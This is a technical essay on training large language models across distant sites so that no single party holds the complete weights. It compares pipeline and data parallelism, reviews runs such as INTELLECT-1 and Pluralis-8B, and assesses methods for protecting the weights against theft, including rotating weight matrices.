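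Microsoft plans a network for training across several regions, and Google divided its Gemini 2.5 run among nearby buildings. Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion weights between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. *Multicluster training* notes that Nvidia has also announced networking equipment for this purpose, which its chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls "scale-across". Google and Nvidia used data parallelism between sites, so their runs do not demonstrate training in which no site holds the complete weights. But a link fast enough to average gradients at every step can usually carry a pipeline's activations as well.

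Llama 3 405B is a 2024 model, and newer data centres are far more powerful. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a leading data centre could sustain about 3 × 10²⁰ operations per second in training, 46 times as many as Meta's cluster. If four sites with that much computing power between them trained the same model, they would process 46 times as many tokens per second, and each boundary would carry 32 Tbit/s uncompressed, or 320 Gbit/s with 100-fold compression. The uncompressed traffic would still fit on one pair of fibres, but it would take up about a sixth of MAREA's capacity. Compression would then be valuable to governments too, at least across an ocean.

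### Do larger models make it easier?

Avraham and colleagues rely on the square-cube law, which says that a wider model needs less bandwidth for the same amount of computation. If the number of stages stays fixed and depth grows in proportion to width, the computation per number sent grows with the square of the width.

Latency also matters less as models grow. A round trip takes as long for a large model as for a small one, but it is a smaller share of the time a machine spends on each microbatch. Longer sequences would help further, because the extra work in the attention blocks stays inside each stage. Averaging between copies of a stage becomes no harder, because a larger stage has more weights to send but its steps take proportionally longer.

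The argument holds as long as computing power stays fixed. In the example with newer hardware, a model of the same shape with ten times as many weights would be about 2.15 times as wide, but the sites would process a tenth as many tokens per second, so the traffic at each boundary would fall from 32 to 7 Tbit/s.

But developers usually add computing power when they train a larger model, so that the run does not take years. Over a whole run, the average traffic in one direction across a boundary is

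(training tokens × width × bits per value) / (compression × duration)

A model with ten times the weights of Llama 3 405B would normally train on about ten times as much text. Finishing in the same time would require a hundred times the computing power and raise the boundary traffic about 21-fold, from 0.7 to 15 Tbit/s. Each transmitted bit would support more computation, as Avraham and colleagues say, but the sites would still need faster links.

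This problem matters less to Pluralis than to a group of governments, because each machine that joins a volunteer network brings its own internet connection, whereas a data centre that adds processors keeps the same few cables. Keeping a full copy of the model at each site would not avoid the problem. If the batch size grew with the square root of the amount of training text, ordinary data parallelism would need about 32 times the bandwidth in this example, so the pipeline would compare no worse with it than before.

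Mixture-of-experts models weaken the argument more. Avraham and colleagues analyse a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Epoch AI assumes that a future model would use one weight in 18. If a 405-billion-weight model of the same width did that, the same processors could handle 18 times as many tokens per second, and each uncompressed boundary would need about 13 Tbit/s instead of 0.7. DiLoCo's traffic would also rise if the batch stayed the same, but developers could offset this with larger batches or less frequent exchanges, neither of which would help a pipeline.

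The first limit Avraham and colleagues acknowledge is the number of stages. Home computers have little memory, so a larger model needs more stages, and every stage adds delay. Agora makes this worse because activations return to the trainer, the program that chooses the route, after each stage instead of going directly to the next. With seven stages, a microbatch makes 14 round trips, or 1.1 seconds of travel at 80 milliseconds each. Agora hides this delay by running hundreds of trainers at once, but they all find machines through a shared directory, which slows down as the number of trainers grows.

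Four governments could keep four stages however large the model became. A pipeline across 20 sites would be harder to run because each microbatch would cross between sites 38 times. At 40 milliseconds per crossing, that takes 1.5 seconds, a quarter of the time needed for one training step of a Llama-sized model.

Another limit is the time it takes to load a stage. A middle stage of Pluralis-8B has about 0.9 billion weights, so its optimizer state, at 12 bytes per weight, is about 11 GB. A machine joining the run can download that in a little over seven minutes at 200 Mbit/s. A single layer of Llama 3 405B has 3.2 billion weights and an optimizer state of 39 GB, which would take 26 minutes at the same speed. By then the copy would be badly out of date. Larger stages also mean larger averaging exchanges, which are more likely to fail partway through. These problems affect networks in which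 machines come and go, but would matter little for permanent sites. At 100 Gbit/s, a quarter of the optimizer state for Llama 3 405B would take less than two minutes to transfer.

### The methods compared

This table summarises the four-site example with 16-bit values. The delay column shows the one-way latency that would lengthen training by about 10%, assuming the sites process other microbatches during the rest of the waiting time.

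| Method | What one site holds | Received by the busiest site | One-way delay that adds 10% | Grade of weight denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A full copy | 1.6 Tbit/s | 300 ms | None |
| DiLoCo, H = 100 | A full copy | 16 Gbit/s | 30 s, or several minutes with eager updates | None |
| Pipeline, uncompressed | A quarter of the layers | 1.4 Tbit/s | 100 ms | 2 |
| Pipeline, compressed 100-fold (untested at this size) | A quarter of the layers | 14 Gbit/s | 100 ms | 2 |
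| Tensor parallelism | A quarter of every layer | 530 Tbit/s | About 1 ms | 2 |
| Expert parallelism | The common parts and a quarter of the experts | At least 67 Tbit/s | About 1 ms | 2 |

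## What INTELLECT-1, Pluralis-8B and other long-distance runs showed

Several groups have trained models with 7 to 72 billion weights over the internet. The larger runs kept a full copy of the model at every site, so they are evidence about long-distance training but not about weight denial. The runs that split the model across sites have been smaller, and the most detailed results come from Pluralis-8B.

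### Runs with a full copy at every site

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on 1 trillion tokens in October and November 2024. Thirty contributors lent servers with eight Nvidia H100 processors each. The run started with four servers and grew to 14, spread across up to eight data centres in North America, Europe and Asia.

Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, put the connections between servers at 500 Mbit/s to 4 Gbit/s. Under DiLoCo, each server trained alone for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes. Then all the servers stopped to exchange their changes as 8-bit numbers. The length of this pause depended on how far apart they were:

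| Location of the servers | Median exchange | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 s | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 s | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 s | 83.0% |

The servers formed a ring in which each passed data to the next, so the slowest connection limited the speed of the whole exchange. With 10 billion weights, each server sent about 20 GB per exchange, which works out at 1.6 Gbit/s within the United States and 340 Mbit/s worldwide. Connections also slowed down without warning, so a background program kept measuring them and rearranged the ring to avoid the slowest ones. Even so, some worldwide exchanges took twice as long as the median. Jaghouar and colleagues blame part of the delay on the private network software that connected the servers.

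Epoch AI points out that Streaming DiLoCo could avoid much of the 17% of time lost to distance, because it lets sites keep training while the data travels.

It is harder to tell whether distance made the model worse, because Prime Intellect did not train a matching model in one data centre. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5, between Meta's LLaMA-7B (35.1) and LLaMA-13B (46.9), which trained on the same amount of text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 72.3, below both (78.2 and 81.1). INTELLECT-1 and the LLaMA models trained on different text, which could easily account for gaps of this size.

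Each server in INTELLECT-1 had the complete weights, and the run did not try to prevent this. A new participant downloaded the weights directly from an existing one, which took 30 to 60 minutes while everyone else waited. The run shows that distant sites can train together if they communicate every 38 minutes, but it did not test pipeline training, which requires communication many times a minute.

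Covenant-72B repeated the approach with a model seven times larger, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant had at least eight B200s, Nvidia processors one generation newer than the H100. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, and at least 70 did overall. They alternated 20 minutes of training with an exchange that averaged 70 seconds, so training took up 94.5% of the time.

Covenant-72B compares well with models trained in data centres. It scored 67.1 on MMLU, against 65.5 for LLM360 K2 (65 billion weights, 1.4 trillion training tokens) and 65.6 for Llama 2 70B (2 trillion tokens). It scored slightly lower than both on HellaSwag. Again, the training text differed.

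Lidin and colleagues report that participants' connections had at most 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads, but these speeds do not fit their other figures. With 146-fold compression, one participant's changes are about 16 Gbit, which would take 143 seconds to upload at 110 Mbit/s. Each participant also had to download up to 20 such files, which would take more than ten minutes at 500 Mbit/s. The transfer times would be much closer to the reported 70 seconds if the limits were actually in megabytes per second, which is eight times faster. Covenant-72B is therefore good evidence that training with full copies works at 72 billion weights, but weaker evidence that a home connection would be enough.

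### A pipeline across four regions

Ramasinghe and colleagues tested a pipeline across continents in 2025, using a compression method they call subspace networks. They divided a model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers among eight cloud servers in four regions of North America, Europe and Asia. They used two L4s for each layer, 64 in total. The L4 is a small and fairly slow data-centre processor.

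The test was harder than it had to be because no layer was placed in the same region as the next one, so activations crossed between regions 31 times in every forward pass. If each region had held a block of eight consecutive layers, the activations would have crossed only three times.

| Arrangement | Connections | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| All servers in one region | 16 to 27 Gbit/s | Baseline |
| Four regions, compressed | 60 to 350 Mbit/s | Same as the baseline, or slightly faster |
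| Four regions, uncompressed | 60 to 350 Mbit/s | 13 times slower |

The loss also fell as quickly in the compressed run as in the single-region one. This is the most direct evidence that a pipeline can work between continents. The compressed run reached grade 2, since no region had all the layers, but not grade 3, because Pluralis ran all the servers and could collect the layers at any time.

The slow processors made the test easier, because faster ones would have needed faster links. Ramasinghe and colleagues themselves describe decentralised training as mainly for low-end hardware, so a government could not assume that 60 Mbit/s would be enough for its own data centre.

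### Letting outsiders join a pipeline

Pluralis first trained a pipeline with outside contributors in a 2025 run called Node0. Epoch AI mentions a Pluralis model with 7.5 billion weights trained on a volunteer network, presumably in the same run.

Node0's main lesson was about keeping several copies of a stage in agreement. The copies exchanged gradients at every update, compressing them with PowerSGD. The gradient for a weight matrix is itself a large matrix, and PowerSGD approximates it as the product of two thin ones. A 5,120 by 5,120 gradient has 26 million numbers, while two 5,120 by 64 matrices have 655,000 in total, 40 times fewer. Each copy also stores what the approximation missed and adds it to its next gradient.

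This solved the problem of volume, but every copy still had to wait for the exchange to finish before updating its weights. Avraham and colleagues write that the frequency of these exchanges became the main bottleneck. For Pluralis-8B, they switched to averaging a small share of the weights in the background.

Macrocosmos AI has designed a similar system that pays its participants. It runs on Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network, where the company had previously run a contest in which each participant trained a whole model and the best one took the entire reward. That excluded anyone whose hardware could not hold a whole model, and it encouraged participants to keep good models to themselves. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, describe the replacement:

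1. A central program, the orchestrator, assigns each participant a layer.
2. Participants pass activations and gradients to each other through online storage.
3. Those with the same layer periodically merge their weights.
4. A validator picks a participant at random, repeats part of its work and checks that the results match.
5. The participant earns a reward for each backward pass it completed.

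Quinque and colleagues call their results preliminary, and their paper is better evidence of how such a system might work than of how well it performs. The design also shows how checking strangers' work can undermine weight denial. A validator needs a copy of a participant's layer to repeat that participant's work, and it checks a different participant each time. A validator that saved every copy would gradually collect the whole model, although the layers would come from different points in training. IOTA also sends all data to a globally accessible database. If that includes the weights participants upload for merging, collecting the layers would be even easier.

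### The Pluralis-8B run

Pluralis-8B ran for 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, and processed 500 billion tokens. The model had 8.6 billion trainable weights and 32 layers in seven stages, with six layers each in the first and last stages and four in each of the other five. Each update used about 8.4 million tokens and took around 50 seconds.

Pluralis ran the first 5,000 updates entirely on its own machines, then opened the middle stages to the public. It kept the first and last stages to itself, running them on eight and 16 machines respectively, and left four of its own machines in each middle stage. Pluralis therefore had the complete weights, but contributors did not.

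A total of 330 contributor machines took part, though the system admitted only about 60 at a time. More than half had one of two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 or 5090. Pluralis banned more powerful data-centre processors, except the L40S, to test the system under difficult conditions. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, since some left and returned. Computers at 612 internet addresses asked to join, and those at 208 got in, after a median wait of 5.8 hours.

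Volunteers probably supplied less than half of the computing power. The 24 Pluralis machines in the first and last stages were each rated at about 504 trillion operations per second, out of 39,749 trillion for the whole run. If the 20 Pluralis machines in the middle stages were equally fast, the company supplied about 56% of the total. This does not weaken the middle stages as a test of training over the internet.

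### What limited its speed

The Pluralis-8B run settled at about 170,000 tokens per second. To measure its efficiency, Avraham and colleagues divided this by the combined rated speed of the processors, which gave 4.2 tokens per trillion operations. The figure for Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model of similar size, is about 6.7 on a cluster of H100s, so Pluralis-8B was 63% as efficient.

The stages differed a great deal in how busy they were:

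| Stage | Machines | Median wait for data, per microbatch | Median computing time | Processors busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Pluralis only | 19 ms | 293 ms | 87% |
| Middle five | Pluralis and contributors | 128 to 150 ms | 255 to 306 ms | 42 to 50% |
| Last | Pluralis only | 23 ms | 501 ms | 81% |

The last stage limited the speed of the whole pipeline because it had to run six layers and then calculate a probability for each of 128,256 possible tokens. Pluralis could have added machines to that stage, but more copies of a stage are harder to keep in sync. Pluralis gave the middle stages more capacity than they needed so that machines leaving would not slow the run.

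The middle stages could therefore keep up with a data-centre stage at 170,000 tokens per second, but this figure doesn't measure their maximum speed. Their spare capacity probably also explains much of the efficiency gap, because the efficiency calculation counts idle processors too.

Contributors' connection speeds still mattered. A typical machine in the middle stages spent about half as much time waiting as computing. Machines with fast processors and slow connections spent 1.5 to 1.9 times as much time waiting as computing.

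To find out what slowed contributors down, Avraham and colleagues counted the microbatches each machine processed per minute. The average fell from 98 among machines with the lowest latency to 58 among those with the highest, but it was about 80 at every level of bandwidth. This suggests that distance matters more than bandwidth, though there are two problems with that conclusion.

Pluralis turned away anyone with less than 200 Mbit/s, so its finding that extra bandwidth did not help applies only above that speed.

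Nearby machines also had different processors from distant ones. L40S cards were in 51% of the machines with latencies below 20 milliseconds and in none of those between 60 and 80. The L40S machines did the most work, at 108 microbatches per minute, compared with 95 for the RTX PRO 6000, which has a rated speed almost 40% higher. The L40S machines may have done well because they were nearby, or the nearby machines may have done well because so many had an L40S. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. Comparing machines with the same card at different distances would help.

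### How far apart the machines were

Avraham and colleagues do not list the machines' locations, but the latency limit roughly indicates how far apart they could have been. Contributors needed a round trip of 80 milliseconds or less, which allows at most 8,000 kilometres of fibre each way. If Pluralis measured latency to its own trainers, the programs that route the microbatches, then contributors across the North Atlantic could have qualified, since London is about 5,600 kilometres from New York. A link between London and Tokyo, about 9,600 kilometres apart, would have been too slow even over a perfectly straight cable, and one across the Pacific would almost certainly have been too slow as well.

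Most contributors were much closer than the limit. The median latency of 28 milliseconds corresponds to at most 2,800 kilometres of fibre, roughly the distance from New York to Denver. The actual distance was probably shorter, because real cables and routers add delays.

The four-region test is therefore better evidence than Pluralis-8B that a pipeline can work between continents, even though it came a year earlier and used only 64 processors. Pluralis-8B is better evidence that a pipeline can run for weeks on unreliable machines, but neither run tested both at once.

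### Whether splitting harmed the model

Pluralis-8B finished with a training loss of 2.41. Loss depends on the text and how it is split into tokens, so this figure means little without a comparison. Avraham and colleagues therefore trained a reference model on the same data in an ordinary cluster, where no machines dropped out and every exchange succeeded. Its loss was slightly lower than Pluralis-8B's throughout the period they compared.

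The reference model used the same compression and sparse averaging, so the small gap measures only the harm from unreliable machines and failed exchanges. To measure the harm from compression as well, Pluralis would have had to train an ordinary model on the same 500 billion tokens.

The reference run also stopped after 27,000 updates, while Pluralis-8B continued to 60,000. Around update 40,000, in one of the most severe tests, a large group of contributors left at the same time and the loss rose. It recovered within a few thousand updates without anyone intervening, which is encouraging, but the reference run had already ended, so there was no undisturbed run to show whether the model had fully caught up.

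The Pluralis-8B run also stopped early, after 60,000 updates. Pluralis had planned 154,900, enough to use its whole dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens once. Developers normally lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, as training goes on, and a model's loss usually improves as the rate approaches its minimum. When the run stopped, the learning rate was still at about 63% of its peak. A completed run would probably have reached a noticeably lower loss, so comparing 2.41 with the final loss of other models would be unfair.

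Smaller experiments give a clearer picture of how much disorder training can tolerate. Avraham and colleagues used a 1-billion-weight model with up to 16 copies of each stage:

- When some machines processed ten times as much text as others, the loss stayed close to that of a run with identical machines.
- When fewer than about 85% of the copies completed each averaging exchange, learning slowed markedly. It recovered once the failing machines had gone.
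- When the backward pass went through different copies from the forward pass, the loss was about 0.4 higher after 8,000 updates. That is a very large difference, and it is why Agora sends each microbatch back the way it came.

In the full run, the averaging machines received 99 to 100% of the weights they expected. Contributors often failed to get back part of the result, most commonly a quarter, and kept their own older values for those weights until the next exchange. During the worst failures the copies drifted apart, but Avraham and colleagues saw no measurable effect on the loss.

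### Compared with the largest models

All these runs were tiny by the standards of leading AI companies. The table compares their total computation with that of Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024. The Covenant-72B figure uses the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token.

| Run | Each site had | Operations | Share of Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | The whole model | 6 × 10²² | 1/630 |
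| Covenant-72B (2026) | The whole model | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1/80 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | One stage per contributor | 3.1 × 10²² | 1/1,200 |

Pluralis-8B used about half as much computation as INTELLECT-1 and a fifteenth as much as Covenant-72B. Weight denial has therefore been done at a much smaller scale than ordinary long-distance training, and it is also harder.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. The gap was closing, because internet training had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the largest runs overall had recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Neither of the 2026 runs in the table exceeds the range Epoch gave for existing projects, and Pluralis-8B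 falls below it. If the computation used in split runs grew 20-fold a year from the level of Pluralis-8B, it would take almost two and a half years to match that of Llama 3 405B.

Even if both trends continued, internet training would not catch up this decade, and it may not keep growing so fast. Epoch expects compression to keep bandwidth from being the limit, but thinks finding enough processors will be harder. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, simulates proteins. At its peak, it could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly half of what training Llama 3 405B required. Bitcoin, which pays its participants, has attracted about $30 billion worth of equipment. Epoch calculates that the same money would buy an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, large enough to train a leading model. Based on these two examples, it concludes that internet training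 networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger.

### Why a few large sites are an easier case

A group of governments would not have to recruit volunteers. It could build or rent a few large data centres and connect them with leased fibre. Epoch lists three difficulties that internet training adds to ordinary training: slow connections, a changing collection of unequal machines, and participants who may not be trustworthy. Leased fibre takes care of the slow connections, and permanent sites would remove most of the problems with changing machines. The Pluralis-8B run gives an idea of how much trouble those caused:

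| Problem | In Pluralis-8B | With four permanent sites |
|---|---|---|
| Machines leaving | 607 departures in about five weeks | Mainly breakdowns, which each site can repair |
| Newcomers catching up | About seven hours before a machine's weights counted | Only after a long outage |
| Machines finding each other | Directory lookups took 9 to 10 times as long once the public joined | Fixed addresses |
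| Averaging between copies | Up to eight times slower in the middle stages | Stays on each site's local network |
| Unequal machines | Middle-stage processors busy less than half the time | Organisers can match each site's capacity to its layers |

The seven hours come from a precaution against out-of-date weights. A newly joined machine spent 400 updates receiving averages from the other copies without processing any text, then 100 more processing text without influencing the shared weights. At 50 seconds per update, the first stage took about five and a half hours and the second almost an hour and a half. A volunteer who switched the machine off overnight would have to repeat both stages.

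Permanent sites could also operate without the 745 trainers that kept the Pluralis-8B pipeline full, because each stage could send its activations directly to the next.

Trust would still be a problem if governments trained a model together. They would know who their partners were, whereas Pluralis had to screen strangers for modified software and false reports. But a government has more resources than a volunteer, and more to gain from secretly copying or damaging the model.

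Pluralis-8B had about 16 copies of each middle stage, so the run continued when machines left. If four governments each held one stage at a single data centre, a fire or power failure at any of them would stop the whole run. A government could guard against this by keeping a second copy of its stage at another data centre on its own territory. Its partners would still have no access to those layers, but the run would stop if the government withdrew from the project.

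## Whether a split run keeps every party from the complete weights

The Pluralis-8B run kept the complete weights from its contributors, but not from Pluralis, the company that organised it. Avraham and colleagues write that under Agora "no single party ever possesses the full weights", yet Pluralis had machines in all seven stages throughout the run. In a multinational project, a partner in charge of the shared services could have the same access.

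### What Pluralis could collect

Pluralis could assemble the model from its own machines at any time. It also received weights in two other ways:

- Its machines saved checkpoints to cloud storage every 500 updates, or about every seven hours. That makes about 120 checkpoints over the run. New contributors downloaded their stage from this store.
- Contributors sent it their weights in every averaging exchange. Only Pluralis machines calculated the averages, because a contributor that left partway through would have spoiled the exchange for everyone else. Each exchange covered 5% of the weights, so Pluralis received a contributor's whole stage within 400 updates, or about five and a half hours.

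A site that only averaged other parties' weights would still collect those weights, even if it trained nothing itself. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" and relied on specific Pluralis machines. Their long-term goal is a system that needs no central organiser.

Contributors had access to much less, because each of their machines held one middle stage at a time. But 176 operators ran the 330 machines, and about half of the internet addresses that gained entry did so again later. Pluralis's admission program sent each newcomer to a stage that needed more capacity, and Avraham and colleagues describe no rule that kept an operator on the same stage. An operator who ran several machines or rejoined repeatedly might therefore have collected several middle stages. All five middle stages together contain only 20 of the 32 layers and about half of the weights,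 so contributors could not get the rest as long as Pluralis alone held the first and last stages.

Pluralis Research's other documents make weaker claims than the Agora paper. *Training Architecture*, which describes an upgraded version of Agora, says that no single contributor holds the complete weights. *Overview* says only that no single processor has to hold the full model, which is true of almost any large training run.

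The upgrade changes how machines find and reach each other. Stages send activations directly to one another, so no single program relays every stage's output. A central store on Pluralis's infrastructure tracks the machines but holds no weights. Pluralis tested this design in September 2026 with a run called Pluralis-13B, which processed 62.4 billion tokens.

Pluralis has published Agora's code, and the training text was already public. But neither the Agora paper nor Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?*, which lists the company's past runs, mentions a release of the finished Pluralis-8B weights. Pluralis is therefore the only party known to have the complete model.

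### Checkpoints, testing and later use

To keep the complete weights from every party, each site would have to store its own checkpoints. For a model the size of Llama 3 405B split across four sites, each site would save about 1.2 terabytes at a time, which is manageable. Coordinating the saves is harder, because the stages fit together only if they come from the same update. If one site fails at update 10,730 and its latest checkpoint is from update 10,500, the other three must also go back to 10,500. All four sites must therefore save at the same updates and keep several older versions.

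The partners can test the model without assembling it. If a test only measures the probability the model assigns to a given answer, the sites run ordinary forward passes and the last site reports the result. Tests that require the model to write an answer are slower, because generating each token takes a pass through all four sites, and the last site must then send the token back to the first. If each of the four transfers between sites takes 40 milliseconds, an answer grows by at most about six tokens per second, although the sites can work on many answers at once.

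Further training, such as teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests, can use the same pipeline as the original run and would need every site's cooperation. A partner may later want a complete copy to run at full speed at home, and granting that request would end weight denial. An agreement would therefore have to cover the model's whole working life, not just its training. It still could not stop people from training an imitation on the model's answers, which is possible however the owners store the weights.

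The partners would also have to trust the software. Agora guards against tampering by checking that contributors run an unmodified version of Pluralis's program, but this check doesn't protect them from Pluralis, which writes the program. Governments would probably want to read the source code and compile it themselves, in case a partner had hidden a function that sent weights abroad.

They could also watch the volume of data leaving each site, which works better if the training traffic is compressed. A quarter of Llama 3 405B takes up about 200 GB in 16-bit form. In the four-site example from earlier, an uncompressed pipeline sends that much across a boundary in 2.3 seconds, so a stolen copy would add little to the normal traffic. With 100-fold compression, the copy would equal nearly four minutes of traffic and be much easier to notice. Governments might therefore have a reason to compress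 even if they have plenty of fibre.

### Spare copies and coalitions

A run with one holder for each stage stops when any site drops out. Giving each stage to two sites lets the run continue if one drops out, but it also makes it easier for a few partners to assemble the model.

Suppose sites A, B, C and D share four stages, and each stage goes to two neighbouring sites:

| Site | Stages it holds |
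|---|---|
| A | 4 and 1 |
| B | 1 and 2 |
| C | 2 and 3 |
| D | 3 and 4 |

Training can now survive the loss of any one site, but sites A and C together hold all four stages, and so do B and D. If only one site held each stage, all four sites would have to combine their stages to get the complete weights.

If a run can continue without certain sites, the remaining sites must have the whole model between them. So if a project can survive the withdrawal of any one of its four members, any three members can take the model together.

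A better design can ensure that no two of the four sites hold the complete weights between them, though any three do. The partners could divide the model into six stages and give each stage to a different pair of sites: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. But each pair of sites would lack only one stage, and Martic and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a party with most of a model might retrain the missing part for a fraction of the original cost.

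Splitting a model by layers protects the weights less as the number of partners grows. Forethought's plan would require six of nine founding countries to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. To enforce the same rule by handing out layers, the project would need a separate part for each possible group of four countries, or 126 parts. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers, so each part could be one layer, and each country would hold 56 of them. Any six countries would together have the whole model, while any five would lack exactly one layer, which in practice they could replace with little trouble.

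Keeping a spare copy in the same country as the original protects against accidents without weakening weight denial. Keeping it abroad does weaken weight denial, but protects against a partner's veto as well as accidents.

### Making stolen pieces go out of date

In a volunteer network, someone can serve one stage, leave, and return under another name to serve a different one. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the weights regularly so that pieces collected at different times do not fit together, while the model as a whole behaves as before.

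They begin by estimating the risk. Suppose the model has S stages with R copies of each, and an attacker controls a fraction p of the machines. The network assigns machines to stages at random and reassigns them over T periods. Without any defence, the attacker's chance of seeing every stage is

(1 − (1 − p)^(RT))^S

With ten stages, ten copies of each, and one machine in a thousand under the attacker's control, the chance is about 1% after 100 periods and more than 99.9% after 1,000.

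The defence uses a random matrix T (unrelated to the number of periods) and its inverse, which undoes T. Suppose one stage ends by multiplying its values by a matrix V, and the next begins by multiplying what it receives by a matrix U. The first stage generates T, replaces V with VT, and sends T and its inverse to the next stage, which replaces U with T⁻¹U. Both then delete T. The two changes cancel out because

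(VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU

Here is an example with matrices of two rows and two columns:

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Old V | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Old U | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| T | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Inverse of T | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |
| New V = VT | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| New U = T⁻¹U | (0, −1) | (2, 1) |

If the values (1, 2) reach V, the four possible combinations give these results:

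| Pieces | First stage sends | Next stage computes |
|---|---|---|
| Old V and old U | (3, 2) | (6, 5) |
| New V and new U | (−2, 3) | (6, 5) |
| Old V and new U | (3, 2) | (4, −1) |
| New V and old U | (−2, 3) | (−4, 1) |

Only matching pieces give the correct answer, (6, 5). A participant who was present for one change could know T and use it to join pieces from just before and just after that change, so Long and colleagues make newcomers wait for two periods. To join pieces separated by several changes, an attacker would need the product of all the matrices used in between.

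A real transformer needs more than this, because each layer adds to the activations it receives instead of replacing them. Those activations must also change form as they pass through the stage, so Long and colleagues put an additional matrix on the path that carries them. That matrix depends on the changes at both ends of the stage, so a stolen stage fits only if the stages on both sides come from nearly the same time, and an attacker has to obtain every stage within three consecutive periods. In the example above, this reduces the chance of success after 1,000 periods to less than one in a trillion, compared with about 0.8% if each matrix depended on only one boundary.

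With this method, operators can still copy the stage on their own machines, but the copy soon stops matching the other stages. Avraham and colleagues therefore overstate the protection when they describe the method as making it impossible to extract weights from a machine.

### What the method costs

Long and colleagues found that changing the matrices every 30 seconds while running a 1-billion-weight model added about 3% to the running time, 0.1% to the data sent and 10% to the memory used. In training, changing them every 100 steps added 1.6% to the time and under 1% to the memory, because training already needs so much of both.

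Repeated changes also cause rounding errors. After 10,000 changes, models using 32-bit numbers performed almost exactly as before, but models using 16-bit numbers became unusable. Keeping a more precise copy on disk, making each change to that copy, and then rounding it again solved the problem.

The matrices would be larger for a bigger model but still manageable. At the width of Llama 3 405B, each would have 268 million numbers and take up about 2 GB in 64-bit form. Even the compressed pipeline's 7 Gbit/s link could send one in under three seconds.

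Long and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, with 124 million to about 1.5 billion weights. The final losses were 3.27, 3.26 and 3.17 with the changing matrices and 3.28, 3.26 and 3.16 without them. These matrices rotate the values without stretching them. Training was much worse with matrices that also stretched the values noticeably. Each run used 1.9 billion tokens, about a sixteenth of the usual recommendation for the largest model, so the method has not yet been tested in a full-length run at that size.

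The method does not work with AdamW, the optimizer that Pluralis-8B used. AdamW keeps an average of each gradient's square, and squaring discards the sign. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have squares of (1, 1), but after a 45-degree rotation their squares are (2, 0) and (0, 2). The stored average is therefore not enough to calculate the average after a rotation. Long and colleagues used Muon instead, which averages only the gradients themselves.

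That choice may conflict with the compression that makes pipelines practical on slow links. Aboudib and colleagues found that models trained with Muon use more directions, which leaves less for compression to remove. Subspace networks also need every site to have the same fixed directions and the same fixed part of the embedding table. Changing matrices are meant to prevent stages from different times from sharing any such fixed reference. Long and colleagues did not test the two methods together, and Avraham and colleagues do not report using changing matrices in the Pluralis-8B run. Partners with fast fibre could avoid the conflict by leaving the activations uncompressed.

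### How much mismatched pieces are worth

An attacker who collected every stage at different times could try to repair the model by training it further. Long and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 1B, with a mismatch between every pair of neighbouring layers. The assembled model was initially no better than a randomly initialised one. Training it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computation needed to train a new model to the same level. For a lower, and therefore better, perplexity of 17, the figure was at least 80%.

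So the pieces had some value, but not much. Long and colleagues argue that even 10% of the original cost would probably be too much for any small group of volunteers. They also considered calculating the missing matrices directly from activations. This would reduce the cost almost to nothing if it worked, but they judge it impractical, mainly because the same text would have to pass through the model at both times.

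All the experiments simulated the network on a single machine, and none used a model with more than about 1.5 billion weights. The tests did not cover attacks that learn secrets indirectly, such as from how long a computation takes. The risk estimates assume that most participants are honest and that any attacker has only a small share of the machines.

### What would carry over to a few governments

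Four governments with permanent stages would not meet those assumptions. Each would run a quarter of the sites, and two acting together would run half. But nobody could collect stages by leaving and rejoining, which is the main threat the method addresses.

This method would do nothing against partners who copied their stages at the same moment, because those copies fit together. It could help against slower theft, because layers copied from one site in March would no longer match layers copied from another in June. Training changes the weights anyway, so stolen pieces already lose some of their value during a run. Once training ends, the weights stay the same, and without this method a stolen stage would remain useful for as long as the model was in service. Long and colleagues call this the hardest case for the same reason, and governments would probably gain most from the method then.

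The method relies on neighbouring sites, which both know each new matrix, to delete it. A government could keep a record instead, and its partners could not easily tell. If all four sites save checkpoints of their stages after the same update, those copies will also fit together for anyone who obtains them. To prevent this, the sites would have to apply every new matrix to their stored copies too, or delete the old ones.

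The computing power needed for repair is also less of a deterrent to a government. If repair takes 60% of the computing power used in the original run, a government that supplied a quarter of that run would need only 2.4 times what it had contributed. A four-site model may need even less. The test had 15 mismatches in a 16-layer model, whereas four sites have only three boundaries, and the layers within each stage would still fit together. Long and colleagues also found that models with few mismatches learned best at settings close to those used for adjusting a finished model, which suggests that they need less repair. Nobody has published how much computing power repair takes with three boundaries, and governments would need to know that before relying on this method.

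### Full copies in protected hardware

Another approach gives each site a full copy but tries to stop the operator from reading it. Some processors have a protected mode, known as confidential computing, in which they encrypt data that leaves the chip and produce a signed statement of which software they are running. The partners would send the key for the weights only to machines with a valid statement. The sites could then train with DiLoCo, and losing one of them would do little harm.

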